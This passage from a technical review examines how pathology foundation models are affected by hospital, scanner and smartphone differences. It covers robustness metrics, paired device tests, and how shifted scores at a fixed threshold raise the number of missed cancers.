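- SOᵢ is the number with the same class from another centre.
- OSᵢ is the number with another class from the same centre.

The index adds these counts over all patches:

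RI = Σ SOᵢ / Σ (SOᵢ + OSᵢ)

A score of 1 means every informative neighbour matches on biology, and 0 means every one matches on the centre. The invented example below uses three patches with 11 neighbours each.

| Patch | Same class, same centre | Same class, other centre (SO) | Other class, same centre (OS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Here, a total of 2 neighbours share only the class (SO) and 5 share only the centre (OS), so the index is 2/7, or 0.29. The January 2025 formula would divide the 28 neighbours of the same class by the 31 from the same centre, giving 0.90. That looks nearly balanced because both counts include the 26 neighbours that share both class and centre. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

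All 20 models had robustness problems. A simple classifier could identify a patch's hospital from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed PathoROB with the company Aignostics and others. One model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. Aignostics sells pathology AI and uses PathoROB scores to promote its own foundation model, but the data and code are public, and another group has since used them to test the index itself.

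### A margin for every patch

That group's paper, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026), found that the index often depends on a minority of the patches. In the example above, patch 3 has no informative neighbours, so it has no effect on the score. On the Camelyon set, with 11 neighbours per patch, more than half the patches had no informative neighbours for every model. The first informative neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest.

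Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from each patch until they have found five neighbours of each informative kind. If d_SO is the average distance to the five that share only the class, and d_OS is the average distance to the five that share only the centre, the patch's margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A patch has a positive margin when tissue of the same class from another centre is closer to it than tissue of another class from the same centre. At a margin of 0.20, the patches that share only its centre are 1.5 times as far away as those that share only its class. Each patch has its own score, so a large group of vulnerable patches is visible even when the average is good.

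The table shows Camelyon results for six of the 20 pathology models and for DINOv2-B, a model trained on everyday photographs. The two accuracy columns give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Slides in pretraining | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, which centre | Robustness index | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
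|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 100,000 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | none | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 34.5% |

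All six pathology models separate tumour from normal tissue very well, so testing that task alone would show little difference between them. But for Hibou-L, almost every patch is closer to different tissue from its own hospital than to matching tissue from the other hospital. DINOv2-B, which was never trained on slides, has a higher index than four of the six. Pretraining on pathology slides can evidently make models more sensitive to laboratory differences as well as to biology.

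A model's robustness score also depends on the dataset used to measure it. Phikon-v2's index is 0.02 on Camelyon, 0.55 on TCGA 4×4 and 0.74 on Tolkach-ESCA. A clinic therefore cannot treat one score as a model's general level of robustness, although the models ranked similarly on all three datasets.

### What happens as the centre predicts the class

A low index shows that a model's features are vulnerable, but not that its diagnoses will be wrong. PathoROB tests whether the vulnerability causes errors by creating a shortcut in the training data. Researchers repeatedly train a simple classifier on features from the unchanged foundation model. At first, the training images for each class come equally from each centre. The researchers then shift the mix until the centre perfectly predicts the class, while keeping the number of images from each class and the number from each centre constant.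 The test set stays balanced, so a classifier that relies on the centre loses accuracy.

Cramér's V measures the link between centre and class, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). If the two classes are equally common and the two centres are equally large, V equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of one class that comes from its main centre. For example, if hospital A supplies 90% of the cancer slides and hospital B supplies 90% of the benign slides, V is 0.8.

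Grisi and colleagues repeated this test with the 20 patch models. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 when the test images came from hospitals used in training. The PathoROB index predicted the losses about as well (0.86 to 0.92), even though it depends on a minority of patches. For images from new centres, the margin's correlation fell to between 0.64 and 0.85, because accuracy there also depends on how well the classifier generalises to unfamiliar images.

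The team also tested four models that produce one feature vector for a whole slide. They trained classifiers to detect cancer in Dutch and Swedish prostate biopsies from PANDA, then tested them on biopsies from the same two hospitals and on 324 of the Iraqi biopsies from Erbil. The table gives each classifier's loss as a share of its above-chance accuracy when V was 0. On this scale, in a two-way task, a fall from 60% to 50% is a complete loss, and a fall from 95% to 79% is a loss of about a third.

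| Slide model | Average loss, Dutch and Swedish biopsies | Average loss, Iraqi biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | 6.5% | 4.8% gain |
| PRISM | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| TITAN | 18.9% | 12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 24.5% | 10.7% |

These figures are averages over the whole range of V, so the loss is probably larger when the centre predicts the class perfectly. MOOZY may have had an advantage because its pretraining data included PANDA.

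Prov-GigaPath's loss on the Iraqi biopsies was smaller because its classifier was already performing poorly there. Even with no shortcut in the training data, its balanced accuracy was only 54.8%, barely better than guessing, so something other than the deliberate shortcut had already made it fail. The result covers one model with a simple classifier trained on a few hundred slides, but poor image quality is an unlikely explanation because the biopsies had been freshly cut and professionally scanned.

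### Training at one hospital and testing at another

*Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (Gustafsson and Rantalainen, 2024) found a similar failure on PANDA. The study trained classifiers to grade prostate biopsies using features from 11 pathology foundation models. With features from the UNI model, the weighted kappa was 0.888 when the classifier was trained and tested on a mixture of Dutch and Swedish slides, but 0.247 when it was trained on Dutch slides alone and tested on Swedish ones. The lower score varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.138, but performance dropped sharply for every model.

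The two hospitals also had different proportions of each grade. When Gustafsson and Rantalainen equalised these proportions, the drop in performance shrank only slightly. When they changed the mix of grades within the Dutch slides, most classifiers performed only a little worse. The researchers therefore attribute most of the failure to the images, which differ in preparation, staining and scanner. In plots of the features, the slides formed separate clusters by hospital, while the grades overlapped. The Swedish slides split into two clusters, probably because the hospital used two scanners.

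But equalising the grades doesn't remove differences in how people assigned them. The Dutch labels came from routine reports and the Swedish ones from a single specialist. Some of the drop may reflect this difference, although it is unlikely to explain a kappa as low as 0.247. The researchers also left out colour correction and random colour changes in training, to study the natural difference between the hospitals. A developer who used these methods might see a smaller drop.

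Adding more Dutch training slides improved results on Dutch slides but not on Swedish ones, where results sometimes got worse. Replacing a small share of the Dutch training slides with Swedish ones brought performance close to that of a classifier trained only on Swedish slides. The Swedish slides would have taught the classifier both the look of the Swedish images and the specialist's grading habits, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show that training on slides from two hospitals would help at a third.

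### When recognising the centre causes an error

The Dutch-to-Swedish failure was not a shortcut of the kind that Hospitals A and B would create. All the training slides came from one hospital, so the hospital could not have helped to predict the grade. A simplified formula shows how the centre can still cause errors. Suppose a classifier's score for a slide is

s = w_b × b + w_c × c

where b is the evidence of disease in the features, c is the part that varies with the centre, and w_b and w_c are the weights that the classifier gives them. Real features don't separate this neatly, but the formula distinguishes recognising a centre from relying on it. Someone can identify the centre whenever c differs between centres. The diagnosis changes only if w_c is not zero and the difference is large enough to move a score across the operating threshold.

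If the centre a slide comes from predicts the disease in the training data, the model learns to use staining and other visual traits of that centre because doing so reduces the error. If all the slides come from one centre, these traits hardly vary, so training provides little evidence about how much weight they should have. The weight may still be large if the same features respond to both disease and staining. For example, dark nuclei can be a sign of cancer or of a heavy stain, so at a new hospital with a heavier stain, the scores of healthy and diseased patients would rise together. Training on several centres with a similar mix of diseases should push the weight towards zero, because the traits then vary without predicting the disease.

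High accuracy in identifying the centre is therefore not a diagnostic fault in itself. A classifier using Virchow2's features can identify the centre 95.7% of the time on Camelyon, yet biology outweighs the centre for most patches. The amount of centre information still matters. Across the 20 models, margins tended to be lower when the centre could be identified more accurately from the features, with a rank correlation of −0.94.

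A good margin also doesn't guarantee good results at a new hospital. CONCH tied with Virchow2 for the highest typical margin on Camelyon, but Gustafsson and Rantalainen found that CONCH was among the weakest models in the move from Dutch to Swedish slides. H0-mini, a smaller model designed for robustness, showed no clear advantage in that test over the larger model it was derived from. The index and the margin are useful for rejecting fragile models early, but they can't replace external validation.

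### Whether larger pretraining solves the problem

A model pretrained on more slides has had more chances to learn which differences between images don't matter, and some of the evidence suggests that this helps. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the most robust in PathoROB. UNI2-h, trained on at least three and a half times as many slides as UNI, scored 0.52 on the Camelyon index, compared with UNI's 0.11. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight models on 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Virchow2, which was pretrained on the most slides, classified the tumours best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.8%. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* found that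 some foundation models performed well on soft-tissue tumours despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

But the number of pretraining slides alone is a poor guide to robustness. Hibou-L was pretrained on over a million slides and had the lowest typical margin on Camelyon, while CONCH was pretrained on about 21,400 and tied for the highest. CONCH also learned from over a million captioned images, and because captions usually describe the tissue and not the scanner, they may have directed the model towards biology. Phikon-v2 used more slides than Phikon and was less robust in January 2025. Gustafsson and Rantalainen compared three newer models with predecessors pretrained on half as many slides or fewer, and found only modest, inconsistent gains when moving from Dutch to Swedish slides.

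Diversity may matter more than the number of slides, but these comparisons can't establish that because the models also differ in size and training method. Even Virchow2's collection is not very diverse. Meseguer and colleagues note that 85% of its slides came from one institution. *Atlas 2* (2026) describes a model that Aignostics promotes using PathoROB. The model was trained on 5.5 million slides from three medical institutions in Germany and the United States. Its developers claim leading robustness, but three institutions can supply only a limited range of laboratory conditions. Further training aimed at robustness seems more promising than size alone. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that such training raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

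### From hospital scanners to phones

All of these experiments used whole-slide images, mostly from well-equipped hospitals, so they are only indirect evidence about phone images. They show that differences too small to affect a pathologist's reading can dominate a model's features. A phone changes the image much more than a second professional scanner does, so it could shift the scores further. But we can't infer from a low index between two Dutch hospitals how large that shift would be, or whether it would cause missed cancers or false alarms.

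A model can learn to associate phones with a diagnosis only if its training data includes phone images. Suppose developers combine TCGA, in which nine in ten slides show tumours, with phone images from a clinic where most patients have inflammation or infection. The type of device would then correlate with the diagnosis, and the model could learn that phone images are usually benign. It would score well on a random test set from the same collection but miss cancers in the clinic. To prevent this, the developers would need images of both cancerous and benign tissue from each type of device, in similar proportions.

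## What happens when the same slides are imaged with different devices

The most direct way to measure how a phone or a cheap microscope affects a model is to image the same slide on two devices and run the model on both images. In two such tests with phones and one with a low-cost microscope, AUC fell by between zero and about 0.10. The tests differed in size and design as well as equipment, which explains part of this range. Researchers have compared professional scanners more often, and those results vary too.

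### What a paired test isolates

In a paired test, both images show the same tissue with the same stain and have the same reference diagnosis. If the model's answer changes, the cause is how the image was captured, including the lens, lighting, focus, camera processing and choice of field. The only one of the three forms of distribution shift that can occur is a change in P(x | y), the appearance of the images given the disease.

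Pairing also removes most of the chance variation between patients. Suppose a model's score for slide i on device d is

s_id = t_i + c_d + e_id

where t_i depends on the tissue, c_d is the effect of the device and e_id is random variation between captures. When researchers subtract one slide's scanner score from its phone score, t_i cancels and only the device effect and some noise remain. If each device images different patients, t_i does not cancel, and a device that happens to receive harder cases will look worse than it is. Real devices don't shift every slide equally, but the average difference still measures their average effect.

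*SCORPION* (2025), for example, contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. Results are harder to interpret when each device scans different slides. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a model that identifies how a laboratory fixed its tissue. The AUC was 0.94 on held-out slides from Munich but 0.72 on slides from Augsburg and from Regensburg, where the hospitals used other makes of scanner. The paper attributes the drop to the scanners, but the slides also came from different hospitals, so differences in preparation could account for some of it.

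A paired test starts with a finished slide, so it leaves out problems that arise before imaging. Photographing a well-made slide with a phone doesn't reproduce a long delay before the tissue went into formalin, a section cut too thick or a smear that dried in the air. A paired test also doesn't show how the model would perform on a population with different diseases. In a clinic that has these problems and images its slides with a phone, the model would probably lose more accuracy than a paired test suggests.

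### Thyroid cells on a scanner and a phone

To investigate a thyroid lump, a doctor draws out cells with a fine needle, and a pathologist examines them on a slide. In *Thyroid Cytopathology Cancer Diagnosis from Smartphone Images Using Machine Learning*, Assaad, Dov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise cancer in such samples using images from 964 scanned slides. To test it, they selected 20 regions by hand on each of 100 slides and captured every region with both a scanner and a phone. The comparison is unusually well controlled because both sets of images showed the same cells.

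| Version of the model | AUC, scanner images (confidence interval) | AUC, phone images (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.978 (0.954 to 1.000) | 0.895 (0.823 to 0.966) |
| Retrained with varied colours | 0.976 (0.950 to 1.000) | 0.960 (0.918 to 1.000) |

The original model's AUC fell by 0.083 between the devices, from 0.978 to 0.895, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.019). At the lower AUC, the model ranks a random benign case above a random cancer 10.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as the 2.2% at the higher AUC.

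Assaad and colleagues traced much of the problem to the model's oversensitivity to small colour differences between the phone and the scanner. They found this using histogram matching, which adjusts an image's overall distribution of colours to match that of a reference. They then retrained the model with colour augmentation, which randomly varies the colours of the training images so that the model relies less on exact shades. This recovered 0.065 of the 0.083 lost on phone images and barely lowered the score on scanner images. Retraining can't add detail to a photograph, so the phone images must already have contained most of the information the model needed.

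The remaining gap of 0.016 was not statistically significant (P = 0.309), but that doesn't prove the two devices are equivalent, since the lower end of the interval for phone images is 0.918. Pathologists had an AUC of 0.956 (0.916 to 0.995), almost the same as the retrained model on phone images, but that doesn't prove equivalence either.

The evidence is weaker for the cases where a clinic would most want help. Pathologists sort thyroid samples into six Bethesda categories, and categories 3 to 5 cover samples that are neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. In this group, colour augmentation raised the AUC from 0.883 to 0.962, but the interval for the original model was 0.737 to 1.000, and the improvement could easily be due to chance (P = 0.158).

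Performance levelled off after 15 regions per slide, so collecting the images need not take long. However, someone still had to select those regions.

### Lung and kidney tumours photographed through a microscope

In *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020) found a similar loss in tissue sections. Their weakly supervised method, CLAM, gives each patch an attention score that sets how much the patch counts towards the slide's diagnosis. They trained ten models to distinguish two types of lung cancer and ten to distinguish three types of kidney cancer. All were trained on public whole-slide images and tested on slides from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

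A pathologist looked at each slide through a microscope, chose four to eight representative fields at 20× magnification and photographed them with an ordinary smartphone. The models used all of a slide's photographs to classify it.

On the 131 lung slides, the average AUC was 0.975 with whole-slide images and 0.873 with phone images, a loss of 0.102. On the 135 kidney slides, it fell from 0.973 to 0.921, according to the main text. A figure caption gives 0.912, but the paper's stated loss of 0.051 fits 0.921 better. On phone images, the best single models scored 0.899 for lung and 0.958 for kidney.

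Lu and colleagues suggest that poor focus, uneven lighting, noise, colour shifts and changes in magnification caused the drop. They did not correct for these because they wanted to test the models as they were and keep the computing simple enough for a phone. The photographs also had a black border around the circular field of view, so patches at the edge were partly black, which could lead the model to give too little attention to tumour there. In most cases, the model still gave high attention to tissue with the recognised features of each cancer.

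The test doesn't completely isolate the phone's effect, because the model received the whole slide in one condition and only a few fields in the other. The tissue on the surgical slides covered 142 square millimetres on average. If each field was about 1 mm wide, eight fields would cover about 6 square millimetres, or 4% of the tissue. Some of the loss may therefore come from having less tissue to examine.

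Results on scanned biopsies are consistent with this. The same models had an average AUC of 0.902 on lung biopsies, which yielded about 820 patches per slide compared with 24,714 for surgical lung slides. But the biopsies were a separate set, and many of the lung ones contained tumours that pathologists find hard to classify without extra stains, so these results can't show how much of the loss on phone images was due to missing tissue. To find out, researchers would need to run the models on the same four to eight fields cut from the scanned images, as Assaad and colleagues did with thyroid regions.

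Every slide in the phone test contained cancer, so a mistake meant naming the wrong type, which can lead to the wrong treatment. The test did not measure how often using a phone would cause a model to miss cancer altogether.

### A $200 microscope and a $200,000 scanner

A third test found no loss. In the 2023 preprint *Validating a low-cost, open-source, locally manufactured workstation and computational pipeline*, Choudhury, Dolezal and colleagues compared a $200,000 scanner with their own build of the OpenFlexure, a microscope that anyone can 3D-print from a public design. Their version cost about $200 and used a $35 Raspberry Pi computer to run the models. The journal version is *Developing a low-cost, open-source, locally manufactured workstation and computational pipeline* (2024).

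The team trained two models on TCGA slides. One predicted whether a head and neck cancer was linked to human papillomavirus (HPV), and the other distinguished the same two types of lung cancer that CLAM did. They tested each model on ten slides from the University of Chicago, five from each group. They used the cheap microscope to photograph five regions per slide that they already knew were highly informative.

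| Task | AUC by patient, scanner | AUC by patient, cheap microscope | AUC by patch, scanner | AUC by patch, cheap microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV status | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Lung cancer type | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With five patients in each group, there are only 25 pairs to rank. For HPV, the scanner's 0.92 corresponds to 23 correctly ranked pairs and the microscope's 1.00 to all 25. The microscope's apparent advantage of two pairs is too small to show a real difference between the devices.

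The cheap microscope also scored slightly higher when the team evaluated each patch separately. The choice of regions is a more likely explanation than the lens. The microscope's patches came only from the informative regions, whereas the scanner's came from the whole slide, including less informative tissue. The cheaper lens is unlikely to have improved the images, many of which had some blur or colour distortion, and choosing the regions may have hidden a loss in performance caused by the device.

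The predictions from the two devices were strongly correlated, with an R² of 0.97 for HPV and 0.87 for lung. R² measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can be high even if one device gives consistently higher scores. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the selected regions, and call their result a proof of concept.

### Why the three tests disagree

Cancer type alone can't explain the disagreement, because the Boston and Chicago tests used the same lung task. Sample size explains much more of it. Suppose the cheap microscope had reduced the AUC to 0.873, as the phone did in Boston. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a test with five patients in each group would still rank all 25 pairs correctly about 23% of the time. The Chicago result is therefore compatible with a substantial loss.

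The Chicago team also used stain normalisation to correct the colours and added random blur and JPEG compression to the training images. Lu and colleagues made no corrections to the phone images. This difference could be important because colour accounted for most of the loss in the thyroid test, and Choudhury and colleagues think stain normalisation contributed to their success.

Magnification may also matter. The Chicago team measured the scale of their microscope's images, about 0.4 µm per pixel, and cut patches that covered the same width of tissue as those used in training. Each patch was 302 µm wide but only 299 pixels across, so the models worked at about 1 µm per pixel, and a nucleus 8 µm wide spanned eight pixels. Reducing the images to this size discards fine detail from both the expensive scanner and the cheap microscope, so a poor lens has less effect on the images the models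 receive. CLAM used 20× images, with about twice as much detail across the same width, and its developers suspected that changes in magnification were among the problems.

The number of fields also differed, and one badly focused photograph matters less among 20 than among four. All three teams relied on people to choose the fields, so none tested what happens when an untrained operator photographs whatever is in view.

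The thyroid result is the most informative of the three about phone capture because both devices imaged the same regions and the sample was reasonably large. It suggests that a model trained only on scanned slides can lose substantial accuracy on phone images, but that training can recover most of it when colour is the main difference. It doesn't show that the same holds for diagnoses that depend on very fine detail.

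### From one professional scanner to another

Scanner comparisons from 2021 and 2022 show that the effect of changing the device can vary greatly by task. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) examined the detection of dividing cells in breast cancer. The images came from one Dutch hospital, which should have kept differences in slide preparation small. The study trained a separate detector on images from each of three scanners, then tested each detector on images from all three. The table gives the F1 scores.

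| Scanner used for training | Tested on Hamamatsu XR | Tested on Aperio CS2 | Tested on Hamamatsu S360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | 0.578 | 0.138 | 0.190 |
| Aperio CS2 | 0.390 | 0.751 | 0.433 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | 0.432 | 0.574 | 0.721 |

The average score fell by about half when the model was tested on images from a different scanner than the one used for training. It was 0.683 with the same scanner. With a different scanner, it was 0.325 according to the abstract but 0.359 according to the results section, and the six scores in the table average 0.359.

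Each scanner digitised slides from a different set of 50 patients, so this was not a true paired test. Each column of the table uses one fixed set of test images, so harder test cases can't explain the differences within a column. However, the training patients varied, and each test set had only ten images. F1 also depends on the operating threshold, so some of the drop in F1 may reflect shifted scores rather than an inability to recognise dividing cells.

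Aubreville also found that a classifier could use the detectors' features to tell the scanners apart with an error below 9%. But how easily it did so barely correlated with detection performance (0.039). This supports the earlier distinction between recognising where an image came from and making errors because of it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022) scanned the same 44 skin tumour samples from dogs on each of five scanners. They trained a model on images from one of them, the Aperio CS2, to outline the tumours. They scored the outlines by intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the model's outline and the hand-drawn one by the total area that either covers, and averaged the scores for tumour, other tissue and background.

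On nine test samples, the model scored 0.76 on the Aperio CS2, the scanner that had supplied its training images, and between 0.78 and 0.84 on the other four scanners. It drew the tumours too small on the CS2 scans. Wilm and colleagues suggest that other scanners may separate the two stains better or produce more useful contrast. The team had excluded six further samples because at least one scan of each had severe faults, so the test doesn't include the worst scans.

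These results may differ so much because the two tasks depend on details of different sizes. A detector identifies a dividing cell by the shape of its chromatin, which is only a few micrometres across. The tumour-outlining model worked at 4 µm per pixel, where a whole nucleus covers about two pixels. Small differences in sharpness could therefore affect the detector but barely change the outlines.

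### Scanner tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent paired tests cover newer models, including pathology foundation models, and many find smaller losses. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes a model that predicts mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of lung cancer treatment. One hospital group rescanned its slides on two more scanners, and the AUC ranged from 0.870 to 0.884 across the three. At two other hospitals, the AUC was 0.772 and 0.808. This suggests that changing the hospital mattered more than changing the scanner, although the sets from those two hospitals contained only 95 and 76 slides.

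*Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports similarly small differences. Its model outlined tumours in one group of samples scanned on five devices. The average Dice score, another measure of overlap between two outlines, ranged from 82.9% to 84.6%.

Other models are less consistent. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) also examined EGFR prediction and found that foundation models' results still depended on the scanner. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* scanned eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses on three devices and trained a separate classifier for each scanner. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM lost accuracy when the classifier was trained on images from one of the other two scanners and tested on images from an Aperio, whereas TITAN and UNI-v2 remained accurate throughout. *UWarp* (2025) compared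 one breast cancer model's predictions on 50 samples across five scanners and found that predictions from one make, 3DHistech, agreed less with the others.

Some models may keep a good AUC across scanners partly because of how their features shift. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* examined tissue from 46 organs imaged on seven scanners. In plots of the features, changing the scanner moved the whole cloud of points but largely preserved its shape. If a shift moved all the diagnostic scores together, the AUC would barely change. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a test on identical slides in which calibration changed with the scanner but the AUC stayed largely stable.

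### Portable scanners

The strongest recent evidence on a device that a small laboratory might use comes from the Iraqi prostate slides. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all 339 slides, each scanned on two large hospital scanners and on the Grundium Ocus40, a compact machine that takes one slide at a time. The researchers tested three models, one designed for prostate cancer and two built on the foundation models UNI and Virchow2. All three were trained to grade prostate cancer on 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides.

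On images from one of the large scanners, the prostate-specific model had an AUC of 0.966, a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 94.5%. The other two models, UNI and Virchow2, had slightly higher sensitivity but lower specificity, at 85.4% and 88.4% respectively. All three did much better than the Prov-GigaPath classifier, which had trained on only a few hundred slides and barely beat chance on the Erbil biopsies.

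The team then checked whether each model gave a slide the same grade on every scanner. Average weighted kappa across the scanner pairs was 0.956 for the prostate-specific model, 0.929 for Virchow2 and 0.905 for UNI. Most slides received identical grades, and most disagreements were by one grade. The pathologists' average agreement with one another was 0.799 on a subset of 59 slides. Switching scanners therefore seems to have changed the models' grades less than switching pathologists changed the human grades.

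High agreement doesn't guarantee that the compact scanner is equally good at detecting cancer. Weighted kappa counts a change from benign to the lowest cancer grade the same as a change between neighbouring cancer grades, although the first could matter far more to the patient. The models also used images at 1 µm per pixel, so the result may not extend to tasks that need finer detail.

The slides were the freshly cut ones, and Muhammad Ali and colleagues explain in their description of the dataset that trained staff rescanned any on which the automatic focus had failed. The images were therefore not field-captured in the sense used here. The few slides on which the model made serious errors had faults from tissue processing, which a different scanner would not remove. The test supports using a compact scanner with good slides and careful operators, but it doesn't show what would happen with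 the faded originals or an untrained user.

Another approach is to design the model around the limits of a cheaper device. *BlurryScope enables compact, cost-effective scanning microscopy for HER2 scoring using deep learning* describes a low-cost scanner that photographs the slide while it moves, which saves time but blurs the image. Its model scores HER2, a protein that helps doctors choose breast cancer treatment. On samples from 284 patients, the model chose the correct score out of four 79.3% of the time, and the correct group 89.7% of the time when the scores were combined into two groups. Because the system was designed for blurred images, these figures don't measure how much accuracy a model trained on sharp scans would lose on the same device.

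### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main results. Losses in two rows can be compared only when both use the same measure, and even then the tasks may differ in difficulty.

| Study | Task | Devices | Clean or original result | Changed-device result | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assaad and colleagues | Detect thyroid cancer | Scanner and phone | AUC 0.978 | AUC 0.895; 0.960 after colour augmentation | 100 slides, 20 regions each |
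| Lu and colleagues | Distinguish two lung cancers | Scanner and phone | AUC 0.975 | AUC 0.873 | 131 slides, 4–8 phone fields each |
| Lu and colleagues | Distinguish three kidney cancers | Scanner and phone | AUC 0.973 | AUC 0.921 | 135 slides, 4–8 phone fields each |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Predict HPV status | Scanner and $200 microscope | AUC 0.92 | AUC 1.00 | 10 slides, 5 microscope regions each |
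| Choudhury and colleagues | Distinguish two lung cancers | Scanner and $200 microscope | AUC 1.00 | AUC 1.00 | 10 slides, 5 microscope regions each |
| Aubreville | Find dividing cells | Three professional scanners | F1 0.683 | F1 0.359 (0.325 in the abstract) | 10 test images per scanner, from different patients |
| Wilm and colleagues | Outline skin tumours in dogs | Five professional scanners | Intersection over union 0.76 | 0.78 to 0.84 | 9 test samples |
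| *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* | Predict EGFR mutation | Three professional scanners | AUC 0.870 | AUC 0.877 and 0.884 | 241 to 294 slides per scanner |
| Muhammad Ali and colleagues | Detect and grade prostate cancer | Two large scanners and one compact scanner | AUC 0.966 on one large scanner | Kappa 0.956 for agreement between scanners | 339 slides |

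## How shifted scores lead to missed disease

Most comparisons of devices report the AUC, but a clinic has to use a score threshold to decide who goes for further tests. If a new camera lowers every score by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but some people with the disease now score below the threshold and go home undiagnosed.

### One threshold on different cameras

Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 in healthy people and a mean of 2.77 in people with the disease, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random diseased score and a random healthy one has a mean of 2.77 and a standard deviation of √2, so

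AUC = Φ(2.77 / √2) ≈ 0.975

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The developers set the threshold at 1.125. Sensitivity is then Φ(2.77 − 1.125), or 95%, and specificity is Φ(1.125), or 87%.

A clinic then installs a camera that lowers every score by 1. The average diseased score falls to 1.77, so sensitivity drops to Φ(1.77 − 1.125), or 74%. Healthy scores fall too, which raises specificity to 98%. The two groups are still 2.77 apart, so the AUC doesn't change. The table shows the results for 10,000 people, of whom 300 (3%) have the disease. It also includes a camera that raises every score by 1.

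| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original camera | 0.975 | 95% | 87% | 15 | 1,264 | 87% |
| Scores lowered by 1 | 0.975 | 74% | 98% | 78 | 163 | 98% |
| Scores raised by 1 | 0.975 | 99.6% | 55% | 1 | 4,368 | 56% |

When scores fall, missed cases rise from 15 to 78, yet overall accuracy improves from 87% to 98%. Accuracy counts every person equally and 97% of these people are healthy, so the 1,101 fewer false alarms raise accuracy more than the 63 additional missed cases lower it. A program that labeled everyone healthy would be 97% accurate even though it would miss all 300 cases.

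The clinic might not notice the problem from its own results. The share of positive results that are correct would rise from 18% to 58%, while the share of negative results that are correct would fall only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The missed patients would be among more than 9,600 people with negative results, and the clinic would find them only by retesting some of those people.

*The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) warns that a model can have a good AUC on two sets of patients even when its scores shift between them, so the best threshold for one set may be wrong for the other. It also recommends that sensitivity and specificity remain stable when the threshold changes slightly. If many patients score close to the threshold, a small shift reclassifies a lot of them.

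### When scores rise

Raising every score by 1 almost eliminates false negatives, but it sends 4,666 people for follow-up instead of 1,549. If the clinic can examine only 2,000 and takes them in order of arrival, it will reach about 128 of the 299 people with the disease who tested positive. The other 171 will be left waiting, more than the 78 missed under the downward shift. Examining the highest scorers first would find about 290, because raising every score equally doesn't change the ranking.

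*Enabling DCIS subtyping* tested models that predict the status of several markers, including HER2, in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast abnormality confined to the milk ducts. On slides from an external dataset, the HER2 models became more likely to predict a positive result. Their sensitivity was 93%, but their specificity was only 31%. Their AUC was also low, at 0.74, so a different threshold could have reduced false alarms only by missing more positive cases.

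### When only the disease frequency changes

A change in disease frequency alone also changes the predictive values, as in the PANDA example. Suppose a referral hospital uses the original camera and threshold on 10,000 patients, 30% of whom have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity are still 95% and 87%, but a positive result is now correct 76% of the time instead of 18%. About one in 42 people who test negative now has the disease, up from one in 563 when the prevalence was 3%.

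*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that a change in prevalence can also make a model's probabilities inaccurate and its threshold unsuitable.

### What the probabilities mean

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 20% probability of disease, about 20 of them should have it. In the camera example, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability p for a score s:

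ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(π / (1 − π)) + 2.77s − 2.77² / 2

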